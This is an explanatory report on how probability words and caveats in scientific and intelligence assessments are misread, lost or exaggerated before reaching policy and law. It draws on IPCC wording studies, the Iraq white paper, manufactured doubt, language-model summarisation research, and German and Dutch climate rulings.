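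Ho and colleagues then tested the new ranges on British and Australian answers to the IPCC sentences. Between 40% and 43% of best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the official ones. Redefining the words helped about as much as printing the official numbers beside them, but more than half of the estimates still fell outside the new ranges. People disagree too much about these words for any set of ranges to suit most of them. The public's definition of "likely" would also be awkward in law, because it would include an outcome with a 45% chance, which will probably not happen.

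Budescu recommends both adopting new ranges that don't overlap and giving a number every time a term appears. Authors could then narrow the range where the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65–75%)". Readers notice such differences. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw the IPCC's full range for "likely" gave answers spanning about 32 points, and those who saw a 10-point range gave answers spanning about 19.

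### Severity, rarity and belief

In ordinary speech, the same probability word can mean different probabilities for different events. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes several experiments on this. People take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they know it rains more in London. Numbers don't fully prevent this. When researchers told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching malaria, those who thought the destination was Calcutta chose stronger words for the risk than those who thought it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher number.

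Patt and Schrag tested whether an event's severity affects how people choose and interpret likelihood words. They divided 152 science students at Boston University into four groups. Two groups played weather forecasters who had to put a 10% chance into words, one for a hurricane hitting Boston and the other for a few snow flurries in September. The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane. The other two groups played television viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Viewers most often put the chance of the hurricane at 1–10% and of the flurries at 10–33%.

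If forecasters exaggerate serious dangers and viewers discount what they hear, the two habits cancel out. But IPCC authors have to use the same word for the same probability, no matter how severe the outcome is. Readers who still discount those words will underestimate how likely the worst outcomes are.

Harris and Corner found the opposite in 2011. According to a summary by Harris and colleagues, people read a term as meaning a higher probability when the outcome was very bad. One likely reason for the conflict is that severe events are usually rare, and Patt and Schrag didn't separate severity from rarity. Their viewers may have given the hurricane a lower probability because hurricanes seldom reach Boston. An earlier experiment by Weber and Hilton supports this explanation. They asked people what a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance", and people gave lower probabilities for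 cancer than for milder conditions. When people were told that all the conditions were equally common, the probabilities they gave rose with severity, then fell again for life-threatening illness.

It is therefore unsettled whether readers take a likelihood word to mean a higher or lower probability when the outcome is severe. There is better evidence that rarity lowers the probability they infer. This matters for AI risk because some of the outcomes that concern assessors have never happened, and a reader who starts from a base rate of zero may take "unlikely" to mean close to "impossible".

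Readers' opinions about the subject can have a similar influence. The Illinois experiment found no consistent link between environmental attitudes and readings of the terms, but Budescu's two later and larger studies did find one. According to *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), people in those studies who believed more strongly in climate change read predictions of it as more probable. The larger samples make the later result more credible. It suggests that two ministers who disagree about a hazard can each read the same sentence as supporting their own view.

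### Other languages

The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so translators have to find equivalents for terms that already confuse English speakers. Harris and colleagues compared readers in Britain and China. They first tested 194 psychology students in London and Shandong, then 185 people in parks in London and Jinan. Participants saw each term alone and gave one number for it.

In both Chinese samples, the median reading was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". Readers gave a separate answer for each term, so averaging and double negatives can't explain these medians. Among the students, readings of the terms other than "about as likely as not" were an average of 32 percentage points from 50% in Britain, but only 20 in China. Only 6% of the Chinese students and 37% of the British students put all seven terms in the intended order. Each country's samples came from one city,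 so the exact gap may not hold nationally.

The researchers also found that the Chinese version of the 2007 report had mistranslated "unlikely" as a word that literally means "impossible". When they showed students this word, 51% gave it a probability of zero, although the IPCC had used "unlikely" for chances of up to one in three. A number beside the word would have exposed the error. In the 2014 study, printing the numbers also brought interpretations in different languages closer together.

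### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

"Unlikely" and "a small probability" can describe the same 20% chance, but they direct readers' attention differently. In two online experiments with 100 people each, Juanchich and colleagues asked how well various explanations fitted a forecast. Participants thought "It is unlikely that there will be a landslide" fitted better with a reason for safety, such as vegetation holding the ground. They thought "There is a small likelihood" fitted a reason to worry, such as a steep slope, better than "unlikely" did.

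The wording also affected decisions. In a role-playing experiment, participants given the positive phrases were less likely to skip a precaution that turned out to be necessary. Participants trusted the positive phrases more and blamed their source less after a wrong decision, but rated the negative phrases as more useful. The result shows that the IPCC's choice of "unlikely" isn't neutral. Positive wording may not be better for every decision, though, because more caution can also cause harm, such as needless evacuations.

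Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) and found a further problem. In one experiment, 481 British residents imagined scientists discussing a temperature forecast. When a scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "there is a small possibility". Participants also saw a graph of sea-level projections and picked a value to complete a sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that no model had projected, and 11% did when it used "a small possibility".

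Many people read "unlikely" as rejecting a claim. An assessor who calls a dangerous capability "unlikely" may mean that good evidence puts its chance at one in four, but readers may think the assessor is dismissing it as speculation. In another of the experiments, participants thought more scientists agreed with a forecast when it said "10–33%" than when it said "unlikely". They also paid more attention to the possibility that the outcome would happen when they saw the number, but their levels of concern about the forecast didn't differ. The effect on perceived agreement weakened when the forecast exceeded what participants themselves expected. So the evidence that wording changes how people see the science is stronger than the evidence that it changes how worried they are.

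### Officials and intelligence analysts

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, whereas the officials who turn findings into rules have experience with technical reports. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, made a similar point to Verma and colleagues, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a word usually don't know it. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, even experts who contribute to IPCC reports placed "likely" within its official range at most half the time.

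In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) tested 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, including eight heads of delegation, and 140 European business students for comparison. They first asked everyone to divide 100% among four ranges of warming by 2100. Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest. Participants then saw a graph of climate model projections for one emissions path and gave new probabilities for that path.

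About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 18% didn't change their view. Most moved toward the forecast but stayed closer to their original view. The students had started with similar views and moved further. A graph that showed every model's result as a separate dot, instead of only a range, brought policymakers closer to the forecast but made no difference to the students.

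The policymakers were more confident in their first answers, which may explain some of this. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to contradict their country's position, even in a survey, or may have answered based on the emissions they expected rather than the path in the question. The experiment used graphs, so it can't show how officials read "likely". But it gives a reason not to assume that officials absorb uncertain findings better than the public, and it shows that a format tested on students may work differently on officials.

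Intelligence agencies provide a closer comparison, because their analysts write probability words for officials every day. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, proposed tying the words to numbers in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. The current US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), does this with seven ranges that don't overlap. British Defence Intelligence has used a different scale. The table compares both with the IPCC's scale and with one of the two sets of ranges that Ho and colleagues derived from the American public.

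| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | British Defence Intelligence | American public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Below 10% | 0–15% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" in an American intelligence report but only "likely" in an IPCC report. The British scale has no term for a chance of 22% or 72%, because it leaves gaps between its ranges. An official working on AI risk might read both climate and security assessments, and knowing one official scale isn't enough to interpret "likely" in both.

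Ho and colleagues also tested the intelligence scales on 27 British analysts. For "likely", 84% of their readings fell within the American range but only 24% within the British one. The American range is wider, which makes a match easier, but it also fits better, since these analysts put "likely" at 74% on average. The American scale did badly at its ends, and none of the readings of "remote chance" fell within its range of 1–5%. The test itself may explain this. The researchers had a similar group of Canadian analysts rate probabilities in steps of 10 points, and if the British analysts used the same steps, they had almost no way to give an answer between 1% and 5%.

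The analysts' 74% for "likely" fits the IPCC's definition much better than the public's usage does. But their average for "very likely" was 83%, below the IPCC's 90%, and their average for "highly unlikely" was 18%. Professional experience seems to help more with moderate terms than with extreme ones. This conclusion is tentative because there were so few analysts and their averages may be noisy.

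Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public sentences from real intelligence reports to test how best to present the ICD 203 ranges. They measured how much the range each person gave for a term overlapped with the official one. If someone gives 1–15% for a term that officially means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only words and 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

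This is good evidence that numbers have to be in the sentence to have much effect. It doesn't prove that readers would use them, because a participant could get a perfect score by copying the numbers in the brackets. The 2014 study used a different measure, so the 66% doesn't show that the intelligence scale works better than the IPCC's.

The remedy in a ministerial brief on the invented Model M would be to write "likely (66–100%)" every time, which adds a few characters. Even if half the readers still missed the intended meaning, they could check it without finding the full report.

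### Language models as readers

Officials increasingly read long reports with the help of language models, which interpret likelihood words differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with results that earlier researchers had pooled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

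This kind of mismatch matters most when the model is writing. If a model calls a danger "unlikely" and means a higher probability than its reader assumes, the reader will underestimate the danger. The gap was somewhat larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the evidence for this difference was weak.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Larger models have since replaced the best ones in this test, so the warning about small models may stay relevant for longer, particularly for an office that runs a small model on its own computers for security.

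The test presented likelihood words on their own, but context can mislead models as it does people. Belem and others, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models interpret the same word as a higher probability when they already treat the statement as true, and that this bias is much larger than in people. A model summarising an assessment could therefore shift its findings towards whatever its training data made seem plausible.

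A model's uncertainty words may also be a poor guide to its own accuracy. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the average meaning people give to 115 such expressions, then had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, use them in answering test questions. Answers that sounded less certain were wrong more often in seven of eight combinations of model and test. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the words predicted errors worse than chance. The researchers got better predictions by estimating what each model's words meant from its record of right and wrong answers. So "likely" from one model may deserve more trust than "likely" from another, and neither necessarily matches the IPCC's "likely". An official who asks a model to summarise a finding can avoid most of this problem by having it copy the original term and its numerical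 range.

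## How qualifiers are lost or exaggerated on the way to a rule

Many qualifiers never reach readers, who can misunderstand even those that arrive intact. Several people rewrite a scientific finding before it becomes a rule, often for readers with less and less time. Researchers who study organisations, weapons programmes and economic forecasts have described how doubts disappear in the process. People have also long exaggerated doubts to prevent a rule.

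### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can't judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and has to trust the person who drew it. This can happen without any dishonesty, and large organisations couldn't work without it, because ministers can't read every study. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the first summary.

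In October 2002, US intelligence agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Three days later, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war, they published a white paper with nearly the same main judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in 2004, and *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, listed several of the differences.

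| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed production of four named agents | Iraq has resumed production, "probably including" the four |
| Chemical stockpile | Agencies have "little specific information", but Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Iraq probably has "a few hundred metric tons" |
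| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some agents and can quickly make and deliver more | Iraq has them and can deliver them, "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons, but the US Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | Most analysts believe they are probably meant to deliver biological weapons |

The committee concluded that cutting the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which could not see the classified version. Officials told its staff that they had removed "we" for style alone, because the paper might appear in the name of the whole government and nobody would know who "we" were. But "we assess" also marked a sentence as a judgement, so removing it made judgements read as facts. Officials did not name the agencies that disagreed about some Iraqi purchases because Iraq might then learn which cover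 story sounded believable. Nobody could tell the committee who had added the words about the US homeland.

John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, was nearly right when he said that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. The public paper added one "probably", but it applied to which agents Iraq was making, not to whether Iraq was making any.

Uncertainty absorption explains only part of this case. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points out that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate, so the white paper was not simply a shortened version of a finished assessment. According to Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the committee also found that the classified estimate contained many caveats but didn't adequately explain to policymakers how uncertain its judgements were. Restoring every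 missing caveat would have made the white paper faithful to the estimate without correcting what the estimate itself got wrong.

### What gets into a summary

People who write summaries also choose which findings to include. In 2007 the IPCC's summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and noted that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow. Its writers left these changes out because they could not agree on how to assess them. Anyone who copied the numbers without the note would have taken 59 centimetres for an upper limit. As *Uncertainty* observes, a levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the top.

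Governments then approve the IPCC's summary sentence by sentence. At the online meeting for the 2021 report on physical science, the Saudi delegation objected to the statement that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. The delegates compromised by naming the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the climate system, and kept "unequivocal". The German delegation wanted stronger wording and asked why the summary called it "virtually certain", and not simply a fact, that land would go on warming more than the ocean. The authors replied that natural variation could hide the difference for a while, so they kept the qualifier.

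In both exchanges the final wording stayed close to the evidence. Approval may affect the summary more before the meeting starts. Authors know which sentences delegates will attack, and *Uncertainty* reports that they decide in advance which ones to defend and which to leave in the longer documents. These omissions are harder to detect than edits because no earlier version of the summary exists for comparison. The prospect of a challenge can also improve a summary. One author called it a "reality check" to have to grade a finding before moving it into the summary.

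### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who built and tested the systems knew their weaknesses. People who supported the missile programme but didn't work on guidance trusted the systems more than the engineers did. Opponents of the programme, including people who preferred bombers, had the most doubts. A graph of perceived uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts high, dips and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

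One dispute arose because the United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific but would have fired them over the Arctic. Critics argued that differences in gravity along the untested route could throw the missiles off target. Supporters regarded the same tests as good evidence of accuracy.

In the invented case of Model M, the officials running the government's AI safety programme would be in the trough, because they depend on the panel's finding but didn't see how messy the trial was. They may turn "medium confidence" into a firm claim. A developer who would have to pay for a safety case has a reason to treat the same words as an admission that nobody knows.

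The trough is a pattern from case studies, and it doesn't always hold. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that the people who build a model can become too attached to it to see its faults, and that scientists who work with observations may judge it better. So the team closest to an AI model may not give the most candid account of its uncertainty.

### The demand for one number

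The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions and come without a measure of uncertainty. One of his main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted an increase of $562 billion. The two figures are $700 billion apart, and neither the office nor Holtz-Eakin indicated that the legislation might have the opposite effect.

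Politicians often ask experts for a single number. Manski retells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A 2011 commentary in Project Syndicate argues that this demand leads experts to understate uncertainty. When they do admit some, they tend to present it as a measurable risk, even if nobody knows all the possible outcomes.

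A threshold eventually needs one value, but the advice behind it can still include the range that legislators need in order to decide how cautious to be.

### Language models that summarise research

Officials can now ask a language model to summarize the research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a result sound broader: omitting who or how many people it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning the result into a recommendation. One original text reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. A model's summary called the drug an "effective and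 safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

The change of tense affects how readers interpret a claim. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that people think unqualified general claims apply more widely than claims made in the past tense or hedged with a word such as "might".

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that human experts had written for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 40 of 100 expert summaries contained such a claim, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 76 of 100 model summaries did, which is not quite twice as many. The experts were also unusually careful writers, so journalists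 or press officers might have done worse. The bias wasn't universal, since summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

Later research tested newer models and measured certainty instead of breadth. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed how certain a scientific finding sounded in 38% to 64% of cases when they only had to paraphrase it, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote it as news. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals 24% of the time, though the journalists had not been given the same task.

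These percentages are approximate. Another language model judged which of two sentences sounded more certain. It matched the average human verdict better than a typical person did, but people often disagreed with one another. The test closest to an official's work used 500 whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues haven't yet fully checked the measure used in this test against human judgement.

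Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse, which matters in a ministry where one brief may summarise another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% had become more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 altered the certainty in 56% of news rewrites, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did so about as often as its smallest version.

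In medicine, a lost "possible" can lead to the wrong treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) gave three models 1,200 clinical documents to summarise for doctors or rewrite for patients. When the models mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and they stated about two in five of these conditions as definite. These figures include conditions that the doctors had ruled out, so they don't measure lost hedges alone. When asked directly, one of the models identified the level of certainty with 78% accuracy, so it seems to have dropped many qualifiers it could recognise.

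Instructions have mixed effects. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Du and colleagues told their models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, and the best result rose to 63%. The second instruction probably worked better because it names the error to avoid, but the studies also used different models and measures. Results are also mixed for another common remedy, setting a model to give its least random answers. This reduced broad claims in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased changes in certainty in the work by Belem and colleagues.

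Some caveats disappear before anyone summarizes a paper. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The drop is consistent with models removing caution when researchers use them to write, but doesn't prove it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The test covered only one model and a few journals, but an official who wants a faithful summary of a study on AI risk still has good reason to give the model the whole paper.

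### Doubt as a way to block a rule

People who oppose a rule can make the evidence look weaker than it is. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies went on saying for decades that nobody had proved smoking causes the disease.

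Many of the doubts tobacco companies raised were real. Scientists could not say which smokers would fall ill, and they did not know every step by which smoke causes a tumour. But the companies presented these uncertainties about details as doubts about whether smoking causes cancer at all. This tactic works because it can create a false impression using only true statements about what scientists don't know.

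In *The (Mis)understanding of Scientific Uncertainty?*, Landström, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues cite research by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showing that the US oil industry used scientific uncertainty in a similar way to resist limits on greenhouse gases. Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist working at the White House, revised official climate reports in 2002 and 2003. Scientists had written that it was difficult to attribute ecological changes to a changing climate, and Cooney changed "difficult" to "extremely difficult". In 2007 a committee of the House of Representatives found that at least 294 White House edits to one climate research plan exaggerated uncertainty or played down the human role in warming.

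These edits added doubt to texts that might have supported regulation. In the same years, officials in the same administration removed doubt from the Iraq white paper, which supported a war. In both cases, investigators could show what had happened because they had two versions to compare.

Some people who stress uncertainty do so in good faith. In 2013 the British government opposed a European ban on neonicotinoids, a group of pesticides, because it thought there wasn't enough evidence that they reduced bee populations. Thirteen EU countries considered the same evidence and supported the ban. British government scientists objected that the worrying studies came from laboratories and didn't reflect conditions in the field. Others replied that farmers used the pesticides so widely that no untreated fields remained for a proper comparison. More studies of the same kind could not have settled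 the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what would count as good evidence.

Manufactured doubt is hard to identify from its wording alone. "More research is needed" could come from a careful scientist or from a company trying to delay regulation by ten years. The tobacco industry's intentions became clear mainly through its internal documents, which lawsuits and leaks made public long after the early decisions about regulation.

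### When the cure for one failure feeds the other

Requiring a caveat on every finding, so that people don't drop them, gives opponents more grounds to object. The IPCC adopted its fixed vocabulary to make its reports clearer, but the vocabulary also gave the Saudi delegation a respectable reason to object at the 2021 meeting. The delegation opposed calling something the "dominant" cause of a change because "dominant" was not one of the official terms. *Uncertainty* describes how such demands can slow approval and cast doubt on statements that are hard to express in numbers.

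Countering manufactured doubt by stating conclusions plainly and keeping disagreements private risks repeating the mistake of the white paper for a better cause. It can also backfire when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. The IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts put a "very high" likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The IPCC admitted in 2010 that the claim was poorly supported, and critics used the error to attack findings with far better evidence.

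Language models have a similar problem. When Belem and colleagues gave them instructions that included keeping the original certainty, the models no longer raised it much more often than they lowered it, but they still changed it in about 40% of rewrites. Most of the errors remained, and an official who checked only whether the summaries were too confident on average would have missed them.

A better approach is to attach each qualifier to the claim it limits and say which findings it affects. The panel on Model M could write, "We do not know how much M helps trained technicians. Our estimate for novices does not depend on this." An opponent could still quote the first sentence alone, but the reply would be on the same page. This won't help when the main finding is in doubt, and the panel then has to state that doubt even though opponents of the rule will repeat it.

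### What researchers have measured

Scientists disagree about how well policymakers handle uncertainty. In 2010, Landström and colleagues interviewed experts, mostly climate scientists, social scientists and people who communicate or fund research. Some said policymakers understood uncertainty very poorly and always began by asking how certain the scientists were. Others disagreed, including a climate scientist on a British advisory committee. The committee had expressed its climate goal as probabilities: an even chance of staying near 2 °C of warming and a negligible chance of reaching 4 °C. The scientist said the government and Parliament had accepted this, which suggests politicians don't always insist on one number.

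The interviewees' views depended less on their field than on how long they had worked with policymakers. Those with long experience thought policymakers could understand uncertainty, and those without it thought they couldn't. Working together may improve understanding on both sides, or correct a prejudice. Alternatively, scientists who find officials hard to talk to may stop working with them. The researchers found interviewees through recommendations, so we can't tell from the study how common either view is. They also recorded what experts believe about officials, not what officials do.

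Researchers have compared papers with their summaries and IPCC chapters with the summaries for policymakers, but very few studies have followed a set of findings all the way into law and counted which qualifiers survive. SAPEA's *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019), a review by European science academies, concludes that there is no objective standard for whether scientific advice has succeeded. Evaluators can measure how satisfied the participants were or whether a policy changed, but people disagree about which changes count as success.

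Counting the qualifiers in a rule's final text would not be enough to show how uncertainty was handled, because officials can account for uncertainty without mentioning it. Researchers would also need the drafts and the officials' reasons.

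## How climate law has handled uncertain findings

Court judgments let readers trace individual IPCC findings into law, because judges have to explain which evidence they relied on. Anyone can compare that explanation with the IPCC's text.

### From a temperature limit to a carbon budget

A government that adopts a temperature limit still has to work out how much carbon dioxide (CO2) its country may emit. To convert the temperature limit into an emissions limit, scientists calculate a carbon budget, the largest total amount of CO2 that people can emit while keeping warming to a given level with a given probability. A budget stated without a probability is therefore incomplete.

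The conversion works because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, published in 2021 as part of the Sixth Assessment, estimates that each 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) causes about 0.45 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Humans had caused 1.07 °C of warming by 2010–2019, which left 0.43 °C before the 1.5 °C limit. Dividing 0.43 by 0.45 suggests room for about 960 gigatonnes. The IPCC's budget for an even chance of staying within the limit is 500 gigatonnes, because it also subtracts the CO2 emitted between that decade and the start of 2020, and allows for warming from other gases and from thawing permafrost.

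The budget shrinks as the required probability rises. If CO2 warms the planet more strongly than the best estimate suggests, less of it will bring the world to 1.5 °C, so a budget that keeps warming within that limit under most of the plausible values has to be smaller. The table shows the remaining budget from the start of 2020, in gigatonnes of CO2.

| Limit on warming | 50% chance of staying within it | 67% chance | 83% chance |
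|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7 °C | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

Raising the chance of staying within 1.5 °C from 50% to 83% therefore means cutting the budget by 200 gigatonnes, or two-fifths. Scientists can calculate the size of that cut, but whether to accept it is a political decision. The IPCC gives the same budget, 900 gigatonnes, for a 17% chance of staying within 1.5 °C and an 83% chance of staying within 2 °C, so a government that planned for global emissions of that amount could truthfully describe its plan either way.

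These probabilities remain in the summary, although shortening a report removes many other qualifiers. An insider writing for the climate science blog RealClimate (2021) called the summary the most prominent place for any finding of the report. But the percentages cover only some of the uncertainty, as the IPCC explains in the notes under its table. They include uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO2 and about feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, but not about how temperatures will behave after net emissions reach zero. That omitted uncertainty could change a budget by 420 gigatonnes in either direction, and larger or smaller cuts in other greenhouse gases could change it by another 220 gigatonnes or more. These amounts are very large for a budget of 400 gigatonnes, so an official who copies "67%" without the notes will make the budget look more certain than it is.

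### Germany's national budget

In December 2019 the German parliament passed a Climate Change Act that required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emissions limits for each economic sector. People living in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court that this was too little. The judges explained their reasoning in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021).

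Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The Act named the aim of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is to keep warming well below 2 °C and preferably to 1.5 °C. The Court adopted this aim as the constitutional standard, but it needed a figure in tonnes to compare with the emissions the Act allowed.

The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts, had already calculated a national carbon budget of 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. To do so, it had to choose a temperature limit (1.75 °C), a probability of staying within it (67%) and a German share of the global budget (1.1%, the country's share of world population). The Act named a temperature, which gave some guidance on the limit, but it didn't name a probability. Germany's share is a question of fairness, and the Court accepted that other ways of dividing the global budget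 were conceivable.

The IPCC's 2021 figures, published after the ruling, show roughly how much the choice of probability matters. For a limit of 1.7 °C, a 1.1% share of the remaining global carbon budget is 9.4 gigatonnes of CO2 for a 50% chance of staying within the limit, 7.7 for a 67% chance and 6.1 for an 83% chance. The Court estimated that the Act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes by 2030. Germany would then have had about 3 gigatonnes left for the years after 2030 under the 50% budget, and almost nothing under the 83% budget. For a limit of 1.5 °C, even the 50% budget would have been only 5.5 gigatonnes, so the Act would have allowed Germany to exceed it before 2030.

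The federal government argued that the uncertainties were too large to draw any conclusions from the estimates. The Court took the uncertainties seriously and listed the IPCC's 2018 figures. The global carbon budget for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5 °C was then 420 gigatonnes. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change that by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Uncertainty about past warming and future cuts in other gases could each change it by 250. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce it by up to 100.

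But the judges rejected the government's conclusion, pointing out that the errors could go either way, so the true budget might just as well be smaller than the Council's estimate. They held that when damage could be serious or irreversible, lawmakers must consider even mere indications of it, provided these are reliable enough. Parliament therefore had to consider the budget, although it was too uncertain for the Court to use as an "exact numerical benchmark".

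The Court rejected the complaint about the emissions allowed up to 2030. These would use up most of the 6.7 gigatonnes without exceeding them, and the Court could not find that parliament had overstepped its powers. But it upheld the complaint about the period after 2030, because the Act did too little to prepare for the drastic cuts people would face with less than 1 gigatonne left. Those cuts could restrict almost every part of their lives. The Court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how the cuts would continue.

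The Court thus treated the same estimate as too uncertain to overturn a target but good enough to prove a risk that parliament had to plan for. Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, finds the operative part of the decision rather limited and attributes this to the remaining uncertainty about the national budget. That fairly describes the ruling on 2030. But enforcing the 6.7 gigatonnes would have turned the Council's choice of a 67% chance and equal shares per person into constitutional law, and parliament had voted on neither.

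### How "25 to 40%" became "at least 25%"

Dutch courts did order their government to meet a specific emissions target. Urgenda, a climate campaign foundation, asked for Dutch greenhouse gas emissions to be cut by 40%, or at least 25%, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A district court ordered the 25% cut in 2015, an appeal court confirmed the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld it.

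The number comes from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment of 2007. Several intermediaries restated it before it reached the order, and most of them dropped some of its qualifications.

| Step | Content | What happened to the qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists link 2 °C to a concentration of greenhouse gases | Staying at or below 450 parts per million in 2100 gives a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2 °C | The chance is explicit, and in 2014 the IPCC called it "likely" (above 66%) |
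| IPCC report of 2007 | To reach 450 parts per million, developed countries must cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 | The range and the group of countries are explicit, but the chance of success is now hidden in the choice of scenario |
| UN climate conferences from 2007 | Governments repeatedly refer to the 25–40% range | The range and the group survive |
| Court of Appeal, 2018 | The range applies to the Netherlands on its own | The group disappears |
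| Final order | The Netherlands must cut emissions by at least 25% | The upper end disappears |

The IPCC got the range of 25 to 40% by analysing different scenarios for cutting emissions, so the range did not express a probability that the right answer lay between the two numbers. The judges therefore could not pick a point in it according to how cautious they wanted to be, as someone can when choosing a column in a carbon budget.

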